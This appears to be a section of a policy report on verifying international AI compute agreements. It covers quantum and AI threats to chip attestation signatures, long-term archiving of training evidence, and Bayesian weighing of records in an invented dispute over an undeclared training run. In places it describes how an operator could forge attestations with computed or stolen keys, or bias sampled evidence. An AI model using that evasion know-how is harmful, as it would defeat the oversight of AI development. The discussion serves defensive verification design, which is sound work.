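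Current AI hardware mostly uses elliptic-curve signatures, which are secure only while a certain mathematical problem stays hard to solve. Intel's SGX and TDX use the 256-bit curve P-256. Nvidia's H100 and AMD's SEV-SNP use the 384-bit curve P-384, and AMD's root certificate uses RSA, an older method. A large quantum computer could break all of them, but nobody has built one that can.

In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST published its plan for replacing today's public-key methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will deprecate these methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). The plan covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, including P-384 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). An executive order, *Securing the Nation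 Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), requires the most important federal systems to have quantum-resistant signatures by 31 December 2031. These dates may move earlier, because NIST said in December that it was planning a more aggressive timeline (CyberScoop, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, 2026).

The dates bind US agencies but not the owners of AI chips. NIST estimates that replacing the algorithms everywhere could take 10 to 20 years. Nvidia burns the H100's identity key into the chip, so a software update probably can't replace it, and an H100 still running in 2032 will sign with P-384. The inspector can work around this by putting a quantum-resistant timestamp on each report the day it arrives. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard, takes 2,420 bytes, according to slides by Regenscheid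 (2026). Timestamping 40,000 reports a day separately would add only about 97 megabytes of signatures daily.

### What AI found in 2026

AI models have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. The clearest published case is HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics (Birch, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, 2026). The number of operations needed to recover a key in the smallest test version fell from about 2^64 to 2^38, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. The same model made an attack on a shortened form of the AES cipher 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack is still impractical (SC Media, *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*, 2026).

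On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on ML-DSA and its sister standard for encryption. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a number that a panel of cryptographers called "galactic" (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). None of these published results threatens a signature that AI chips use.

Unpublished results may affect how long digital evidence stays valid. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the owners of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant methods faster. In a press release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some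 of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards.

In the days after the agency's warning, outsiders could only guess which algorithms it meant. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that P-256 and similar small curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, partly because the guidance still allowed P-384. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384. Google then announced, without explaining why, that Chrome would stop accepting certification authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem covered anything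 using RSA or elliptic curves.

If Valsorda is right, Intel's attestations are the most exposed. A practical attack on P-256 would be worse than a stolen key, because Intel's root certificate also uses P-256. An attacker could compute the root's secret key and certify processors that don't exist. Accepting only reports from known processors would not help, because the attacker could compute their keys too.

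An inspector who holds Intel attestation reports should therefore timestamp them now. This protects them against later forgery, but not against forgery by a state that had already found the weakness. An adjudicator in 2040 would have to include that possibility when estimating the probability that a report was forged in 2027.

Anthropic's attack on HAWK shows that new signature schemes can fail suddenly too. The panel that reviewed the attack advised combining schemes built on different mathematics. An inspector could get one token signed with ML-DSA and another with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both.

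### Whether the hashes will hold

According to *NIST PQC The Road Ahead* (Moody, 2023), a quantum computer would weaken hash functions like SHA-256 much less than signatures, and NIST plans to keep approving these functions. None of the published AI results concerns SHA-256. The official advice suggests that the secret findings don't either, since quantum-resistant signatures themselves rely on hashes and would not help if hashes had failed.

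Researchers described a theoretical attack on the older hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and the first public collision, two different files with the same hash, came in 2017. Despite this long warning, some systems kept using SHA-1 for signatures more than a decade after its deprecation, according to AppViewX's *NIST Releases New Report on Crypto-Agility*. AI may make future warnings much shorter, so inspectors should renew timestamps on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for someone to report a weakness.

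Old commitments may remain valid even after their hash function is broken. To cheat using a collision, the operator must prepare two files with the same hash, one honest and one false, before it commits. A collision method discovered in 2035 therefore would not help the operator replace a file whose hash the inspector received in 2027. The operator would need to find a second file that matches the existing hash, which is much harder. Nobody can practically do this even for MD5, although researchers have been able to produce MD5 collisions since 2004.

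### Closed services, damaged drives and missing machines

Attestation reports can become impossible to verify when a chipmaker closes its checking service. In April 2025 Intel shut down its older attestation service for SGX. Chips that used the service encrypted part of each report so that only Intel could check the signature. An inspector who kept only the raw reports from those chips can no longer verify them, but one who also kept Intel's signed replies from the service can still verify the replies.

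The archive for the May 2027 report should therefore include the random number, the raw report, the chipmaker's signed result, the certificates, that day's revocation lists, the reference values and a copy of the checking program. The operator, the inspector and a neutral party should each hold a full set. The program must be able to check the evidence as of 20 May 2027, since a tool that uses the current date will reject certificates that have since expired.

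Training records are much bigger. For a model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, a checkpoint takes 2 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take 2 petabytes. To continue training from a checkpoint, the inspector also needs the optimizer's running averages, commonly two per weight. At 4 bytes each, they add 8 terabytes per checkpoint, which brings the total for 1,000 checkpoints to 10 petabytes.

Makers of data-center hard drives typically allow for one unrecoverable read error per 10^15 bits read. At that rate, reading 10 petabytes once would produce about 80 errors. Losing a single bit changes the hash of a whole file, so an honest operator could appear to have tampered with the evidence. If the operator hashes each megabyte separately from the start, each error affects only one block, which the operator can restore from another copy.

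Baker and colleagues use a price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive. At that price, one copy of the 10 petabytes costs $450,000. Keeping three copies and replacing the drives in 2032 and 2037 would cost about $4 million, more than a third of the $11 million that the declared run would cost at $2 per chip-hour. Saving fewer checkpoints and recreating the rest on demand would be cheaper, but the operator can't recreate them after scrapping the chips.

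A better plan is for the inspector to draw 50 segments at random in 2027 and replay them while the chips still exist. Both sides sign the results, and the operator keeps only the checkpoints at the start and end of each segment. There are at most 100 of these, so storage costs fall to about $400,000.

If someone repeats the test in 2040, a newer machine may round differently. Baker and colleagues point out that whole-number arithmetic avoids most of this problem for finished models, because the order of additions no longer affects the result. Training mostly uses rounded numbers, but it can also be repeatable. Google trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. If the operator records the order of calculations and the rounding rules, a 2040 machine could imitate the old chip slowly, which may be enough for a few segments. The neutral party could also keep a few 2027-type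 servers in working order.

### Customers' data

To account for all of its chips, the operator may also have to show what the chips did for customers. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' requests and the answers costs on the order of 0.01% of what it costs to process the data, but they assume that the operator keeps the data for only a month. Their prices work out at about 0.019% a month, so thirteen years of storage at the same rate would cost about 3% of the processing cost.

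Privacy is the bigger obstacle to keeping records for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some customers contracts that forbid the company to retain their data. European data-protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary and lets people ask companies to delete it. The law makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, so states could require retention by law, but a large store of private conversations would still attract thieves and spies.

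The operator could keep only the hashes, but once the data is gone, nobody can check what they represented. Hashes alone also become less reliable over time, because replacing an aging hash function requires hashing the original files again.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting large customers keep their own data and produce it on request. That works well for a bank with its own archive, but a customer may have closed or lost the data by 2040. They would let small customers vouch for their own use, since a large violation would need an implausible number of accomplices. But a small customer might not notice that a smaller model had answered, which would make the compute accounting less exact.

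Sampling is the most promising option. The operator shouldn't choose the sample with a rule based on the hashes, because it could alter an input slightly until the hash fell outside the sample. Baker and colleagues would have the inspector pick blindly from hashes it has already received. The operator would store only the selected items and could delete them after the inspector had checked them. After that, nobody could re-examine them if researchers discovered a new kind of forgery in 2035.

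Deletion requests cause more trouble for training data. If the 2027 run used 1.3 trillion tokens, each of its 1,000 segments would contain about 1.3 million documents of 1,000 tokens. If deletion requests had removed one document in 100,000, the average segment would lack 13, and almost no segment could be replayed exactly. This is another reason to replay the sample early.

### How long the law requires records

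Current laws would not preserve the evidence until 2040.

| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | 6 months |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Model documentation | 10 years after release |
| California's SB 53 | Unredacted text of published safety documents | 5 years |
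| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | 6 months |
| US export rules | Records of exports, including chips | 5 years |

A developer that followed the EU code and released the model in December 2027 could destroy its documentation in December 2037. None of these rules specifically requires checkpoints or chip attestations. Periods of six months may suit routine oversight, but a secret run could come to light only when an employee retires or a government falls. An agreement therefore needs its own periods, longest for the small records that reveal the least:

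> (9) The operator, the inspector and a neutral party must each keep all attestations, hashes, certificates, revocation lists, reference values and checking programs for 25 years. The neutral party must timestamp them on arrival with two quantum-resistant signatures based on different mathematical problems, and renew the timestamps every three years or within 30 days of a public warning about an algorithm. The inspector must replay its sample of a declared run within 90 days of the run's end. The operator must keep the checkpoints and training data for the sampled segments for 15 years. It may delete customers' data 90 days after committing to the hashes, unless the inspector has selected that data for a check that is still open.

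## Weighing all the records together in a worked dispute

Even an intact record settles little on its own, and an adjudicator will usually have several that support different conclusions. The invented case below uses likelihood ratios to combine such records. Its probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often honest data centers lose attestations for weeks.

An agreement bans undeclared training runs above 10^24 operations. An operator has 50,000 chips at one site, and for 20 days the 6,000 chips in one hall send no attestations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, those chips could have performed about 4 × 10^24 operations in that time, and could have reached the 10^24 limit in less than five days.

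### From the gap to the opened logs

The inspector alleges that the operator did an undeclared run above the limit in that hall during those 20 days. The operator says that a faulty firmware update broke the reporting and that the chips kept doing declared work.

The expert weighing the evidence should fix the wording of both hypotheses before looking at any results. *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* explains that a likelihood ratio is a valid measure on its own only if exactly one of the two hypotheses must be true. The alternative to the charge must therefore cover every way the operator could have kept the rule, including a fault, an intruder, or a decision to switch off reporting to protect a customer's secrets.

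A badly chosen alternative can inflate the ratio. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) gives the example "he has nothing to do with it" in its 2015 guideline for evaluative reporting. The equivalent here would be "nothing unusual happened in the hall". A hall where nothing unusual happens hardly ever goes silent for 20 days, so any long gap would look like proof of guilt.

Suppose the adjudicator starts at odds of 1 to 20 (a probability of about 5%) that the operator broke the rule. The table adds the evidence one item at a time.

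| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Probability if the operator broke the rule | Probability if it kept the rule | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a violation afterwards | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.05 | 5% |
| The hall sends no attestations for 20 days | 90% | 9% | 10 | 0.5 | 33% |
| The hall keeps using power at the normal rate | 96% | 48% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| The chipmaker reports the same fault at other customers | 16% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 17% |
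| Replays of work from the rest of the site are clean | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0.2 | 17% |

The figures in each row are conditional on the earlier rows. Among honest operators with a silent hall, 48% keep the chips working and the other 52% leave them idle until someone fixes the fault. The 16% allows for a violator who waits for a real fault and uses it as cover. The replays change nothing, because an operator that trained a secret model in one hall could have done honest work in all the others.

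A 17% chance is more than three times the starting suspicion, so the inspector has good reason to ask for more evidence. It isn't enough for a finding, because adjudicators who found a violation in every case like this one would be wrong five times out of six.

The inspector then asks for the hall's logs. The update broke the chips' attestations but not the separate program that sends the inspector hourly hashes of the job records and checkpoints, so the operator has to produce files that match those hashes. Suppose there are only two possible results. In the first, the logs open and replay cleanly, and the declared work fills more than about three quarters of the hall's capacity, which leaves too little for a forbidden run. In the second, the operator can't open the logs. Suppose this happens with 95% of violators and 6.3% of honest operators.

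If the logs stay closed, the likelihood ratio is about 15, the odds rise from 0.2 to 3, and the chance of a violation is 75%. If they open and replay cleanly, the ratio is about 0.05, the odds fall to 0.01, and the chance is 1%. The inspector can also calculate in advance that the logs have a 79% chance of opening and replaying cleanly, so they will probably clear the operator.

If the probability of secret training is 75%, a finding that it happened would be wrong in one case out of four. But the adjudicator can find that the operator broke its duty to keep records without relying on that probability.

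### What would change the answer

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. The evidence considered before the logs multiplies any starting odds by 4 (10 × 2 × 0.2 × 1).

| Starting odds | Before the logs | Logs can't be opened | Logs replay cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.4% | 6% | 0.02% |
| 1 to 100 | 4% | 38% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 20 | 17% | 75% | 1% |
| 1 to 5 | 44% | 92% | 4% |
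| 1 to 1 | 80% | 98% | 17% |

Two governments could accept every ratio in the case and still disagree about guilt because their initial suspicions differed. A rival that initially put the chance of cheating at 50% would still put it at 17% after clean logs, which was the neutral adjudicator's estimate when the inspector asked for them. It often helps to work backwards from the certainty required. With unopened logs, the evidence has a combined ratio of 60, so an adjudicator who wants to be 95% sure of cheating would need to have started at about 24%. The adjudicator can then ask whether anything known before the gap justified that much suspicion.

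A higher forgery probability makes passing logs weaker evidence of compliance and failing logs weaker evidence of a violation. The 1% result assumes that only 5% of violators could produce false logs that open and replay cleanly. The table shows results for higher shares, with the honest failure rate held at 6.3%.

| Violators who can produce clean false logs | Chance of a violation if the logs can't be opened | Chance of a violation if the logs replay cleanly |
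|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 1% |
| 20% | 72% | 4% |
| 50% | 61% | 10% |

The failure rate among honest operators matters just as much. The 6.3% might be right for operators in general but too low for one with this fault. If the bad update also damaged log files, perhaps 30% of affected honest operators would be unable to open theirs. The ratio for unopened logs would then fall from 15 to about 3, and the chance of a violation from 75% to 39%. The adjudicator should therefore ask the chipmaker whether the other affected customers lost logs too.

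### Records that depend on the same key

Suppose the operator can't open the logs of the hall's work but offers a job list, an hourly activity summary and a hash of the finished model instead. An approved program on the servers' CPUs signed all three, with keys certified by one chipmaker. Taken alone, each record has a 20% chance of being a forgery if the operator broke the rule. Multiplying three ratios of 0.2 gives 0.008, which would cut a suspicion of 17% to about 0.2%.

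But an operator that has stolen the signing keys can forge all three records at once. Let *s* be the chance that a violator has such a shared method, and let *g* be the chance that a violator without it could forge any one record by other means. The chance that all *n* records are forgeries is then:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*^*n*

If *s* is 10% and *g* is one in nine, the formula gives 20% for one record, 11% for two and just over 10% for three. Even with a hundred records, it would still give 10%. The three records together reduce the suspicion to 2%, which is twelve times the figure that multiplying gives.

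*Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* (Juchli, Taroni and Aitken, 2025) illustrates the same effect with invented figures for cow pregnancy tests. A positive urine test and a positive blood test each have a ratio of about 50. Because both tests detect the same hormone, their combined ratio is 98 instead of the 2,450 that multiplying would give. A scan detects the fetus itself, so a positive scan multiplies the total by its full ratio of 99. In the dispute, a power meter that the inspector has checked is more like the scan, because a stolen chip key doesn't help anyone falsify its readings. An adjudicator should prefer one such record to ten more signatures from the same maker.

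### Three errors in reasoning

Honest operators in the example have a gap like this one 9% of the time. Given the gap, the chance that the operator is innocent is 67%, because honest operators far outnumber violators at the start. A lawyer for the inspector might confuse the two figures and say that there is only a 9% chance that the operator is innocent.

Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, and judges make the mistake too. The operator's lawyer can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the gap is worthless because most operators that have it are honest, even though it raised the chance of a violation from 5% to 33%. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, suggests that experts' reports include a standard warning that strong support for one account doesn't mean that this account is more likely to be true.

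Another error is to treat a valid signature as proof that a statement is true, when it proves only who wrote it. Juchli and colleagues separate the credibility of a report from the relevance of the event it describes. If the hall really did only declared work for 20 days, the charge fails, so that event is as relevant as possible. But suppose the operator signs a job list that reads "declared work" for each day, and nobody disputes who wrote it. Perhaps 99% of honest operators and 95% of violators would hand over such a list. Dividing 95% by 99% gives a ratio of 0.96, so the list lowers the suspicion only from 17% to 16%.

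The third error, counting one fact twice, is easy to make when records come from the same system. Suppose the hall's daily status messages also stopped, and the inspector treats this as new evidence with a ratio of 10. The odds would rise from 0.2 to 2, and the chance of a violation from 17% to 67%. But if the same program sends the messages and the attestations, a single fault stops both, and the missing messages add no evidence.

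The gap also counts twice if the adjudicator chose the starting odds of 1 to 20 after hearing about it. Double counting can also help the operator. If the expert got the 9% by counting customers affected by this same faulty update, the ratio of 10 already reflects the chipmaker's notice. Applying a further ratio of 0.2 for the notice would wrongly cut the chance from 50% to 17%. The Forensic Science Regulator points out that a court may be unable to tell whether two findings are independent unless an expert tells it.

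### The case for putting numbers on evidence

Most specialists in forensic statistics favor likelihood ratios. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) list the Royal Statistical Society and the American Statistical Association among the supporters of this approach. ENFSI recommends likelihood ratios for every kind of forensic evidence. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute has used them since 2010, though its examiners usually express the result in words.

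Where data are missing, ENFSI lets experts use their own judgment, as long as they state it as a number between 0 and 1, explain its basis and let others examine it. They should estimate how probable each possible finding is under both accounts before they do the tests, so that the results can't shape their expectations. They should also check how much the ratio changes when they change the estimates. An expert who knows too little to give any ratio should say so and offer no view on the strength of the evidence.

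In the invented case, the numbers are useful mainly for showing which disagreements matter. Suppose the inspector thinks that 3% of honest operators have such a gap, and the operator thinks that 29% do. The gap's ratio is 30 on the inspector's figure and about 3 on the operator's, which puts the chance of a violation before the logs at 38% and 6% respectively. Either chance justifies asking for the logs, so the parties needn't settle the argument yet. If the logs can't be opened, the chance rises to 90% or 48%, and the share of honest operators with such a gap becomes the most important question in the hearing.

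### The critics and the courts

Critics reply that guessed numbers look more reliable than they are. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, objects to an expert who gave a bundle of evidence a ratio of 5 without saying why it wasn't 2 or 25. Such differences grow when an expert multiplies many ratios. Meester also warns that estimates from different sources can contradict each other. An expert who claimed that opened and unopened logs both make a violation more likely would make this mistake, because if one result raises suspicion, the other must lower it.

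Experts' guesses can also be far off. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and missed by 20 percentage points on average. An error of that size would raise the 9% for honest gaps to 29%. According to *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), a ratio is personal to whoever weighs the evidence, and an expert who reports one should include an extensive analysis of its uncertainty.

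Overill and Collie (2021), in *Quantitative evaluation of the results of digital forensic investigations*, want digital forensics to quantify its results, which it generally doesn't do. One of their examples is a ratio of 164,000 in favor of the prosecution, calculated from 20 internet auction fraud cases in Hong Kong. The probabilities behind it came from a survey of the customs investigators involved in those prosecutions. An inspector's staff would be an equally poor source for the ratios in a dispute between rivals.

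Several courts have rejected such calculations. According to Meester, parties in the Netherlands submitted probability calculations covering a whole case at least five times over a few years, and the courts dismissed all of them. One court objected in its verdict that "the use of numbers creates an impression of objectivity". In *Regina v Adams*, a 1996 English rape appeal over a DNA match, the court said that Bayes' theorem, the rule used above for updating odds, drew juries into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity".

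*Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) analyzes the most disputed ruling, *R v T* (2010). An expert had compared shoeprints at a murder scene with the defendant's Nike trainers. The sole pattern appeared on 20% of the shoes his laboratory had examined, which gave a likelihood ratio of 5. He combined this with ratios for size, wear and damage to reach about 100, but told the jury only that there was "moderate" scientific support for a match. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal, criticized him for leaving the calculation out of his report, and said that experts shouldn't use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with firm statistics.

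The court had reason to worry about the data. The jury had also heard that Nike distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole in roughly ten years, while people in Britain bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven. On those figures the pattern is much rarer than 20%, and its ratio would be in the hundreds. An adjudicator in a chip dispute would also have to choose a reference group, and could take the honest failure rate from all data centers or only from those running the faulty firmware.

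The court preferred "could have made" the mark, which it thought was more precise than "moderate support", but that wording is worse. Redmayne and colleagues answer that it leaves open that any other shoe in the world made the mark, and that jurors may hear it as "probably made". An inspector who testified that the silent chips "could have trained" a forbidden model would be making the same kind of statement, since it's true of any 6,000 working chips left unobserved for 20 days.

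Redmayne and colleagues also note that separate ratios for each feature let a second expert check the first expert's work, as happened in *R v T*. In a 2013 judgment published by The National Archives, the English Court of Appeal held that a court may admit an expert's evaluation without reliable statistics if the evaluation has another sufficiently reliable basis.

### A scale in words

The Forensic Science Regulator's 2026 guidance offers a compromise. An expert with good data should report the number. One with limited data should give only its order of magnitude, together with words from a fixed scale. One relying on experience alone should use the words and say that other experts may differ. An expert who combines several findings should report the result in the way set out for the finding with the weakest basis.

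The table applies the Regulator's scale to the invented case. A ratio below 1 favors the operator, so the expert takes its reciprocal and swaps the two accounts.

| Ratio | How much more probable the findings are under one account | Examples from the case |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 to 3 | No more probable: the findings don't help | Power use; clean replays elsewhere |
| About 3 to 10 | Slightly more probable | The chipmaker's notice, for the operator; all the evidence before the logs, against it |
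| About 10 to 100 | More probable | The gap and unopened logs, against the operator; clean logs, for it |
| About 100 to 1,000 | Much more probable | None |
| About 1,000 to 10,000 | Very much more probable | None |

The verbal scale keeps an expert from claiming more precision than the data support, but an adjudicator can't reliably combine its ratings. The gap counts as 10 to 100 against the operator, the power use as 1 to 3 against it, and the notice as 3 to 10 in its favor. Combined, these ranges give anything from 1 to 100 against the operator. With starting odds of 1 to 20, the chance of a violation could be anywhere from 5% to 83%. The expert therefore has to assess the findings jointly before choosing a verbal rating.

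Jurors also vary widely in what they take such phrases to mean, though they usually rank them in about the right order, according to one review that Morrison and colleagues quote. Jurors understand numbers poorly too, even when they prefer to hear them. Morrison and colleagues examined 17 papers and concluded that nobody yet knows the best way to present a likelihood ratio.

In disputes over AI training, numbers are most useful in the expert's working notes, where both sides can test them. The expert should give exact figures for the chance that random replays would miss a false segment and for error rates from planted tests, but not for how often long gaps occur in honest records until a pilot has measured it. Every total in the invented case depends on a guess at that rate, so the expert should report the total in words with a rough range. The adjudicator should then give reasons for the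 finding that would still make sense to someone who rejected the starting odds.

### Checklist for an adjudicator

1. Write down the exact charge, including the chips, dates and limit, and the operator's account. If either changes, weigh all the evidence again. If the operator offers no account, state the alternative you used and let the operator replace it.
2. Decide whether the operator broke a duty to report or keep records. That finding may need no probabilities.
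3. Calculate whether the chips could have done the forbidden work in the time available. If they couldn't, even with earlier gaps included, dismiss that charge.
4. Choose starting odds that leave out the evidence in dispute. Then try a much lower and a much higher figure.
5. For each record, find out who made it, who could have altered it, and when the inspector received the record or its hash.
6. Ask how often a violator would produce this record and how often an honest operator would. Ask where both figures come from.
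7. For each valid signature, ask whether it shows that the statement is true or only who signed it.
8. Group records that share a key, a chipmaker, a program or a possible fault. Count each group once unless an expert can show what a further record adds.
9. List the evidence that favors the operator, and any record that you would expect to see but haven't.
10. Repeat the calculation with the figures each side prefers. If the outcome changes, find the figure responsible and ask for evidence about it.
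11. Before ordering another test, write down what each possible result would do to the odds. Skip any test that couldn't change the decision.
12. Never present a likelihood ratio as the chance of guilt. Give the reasons for the finding in words, attach the calculation, and say what new evidence would reopen the case.
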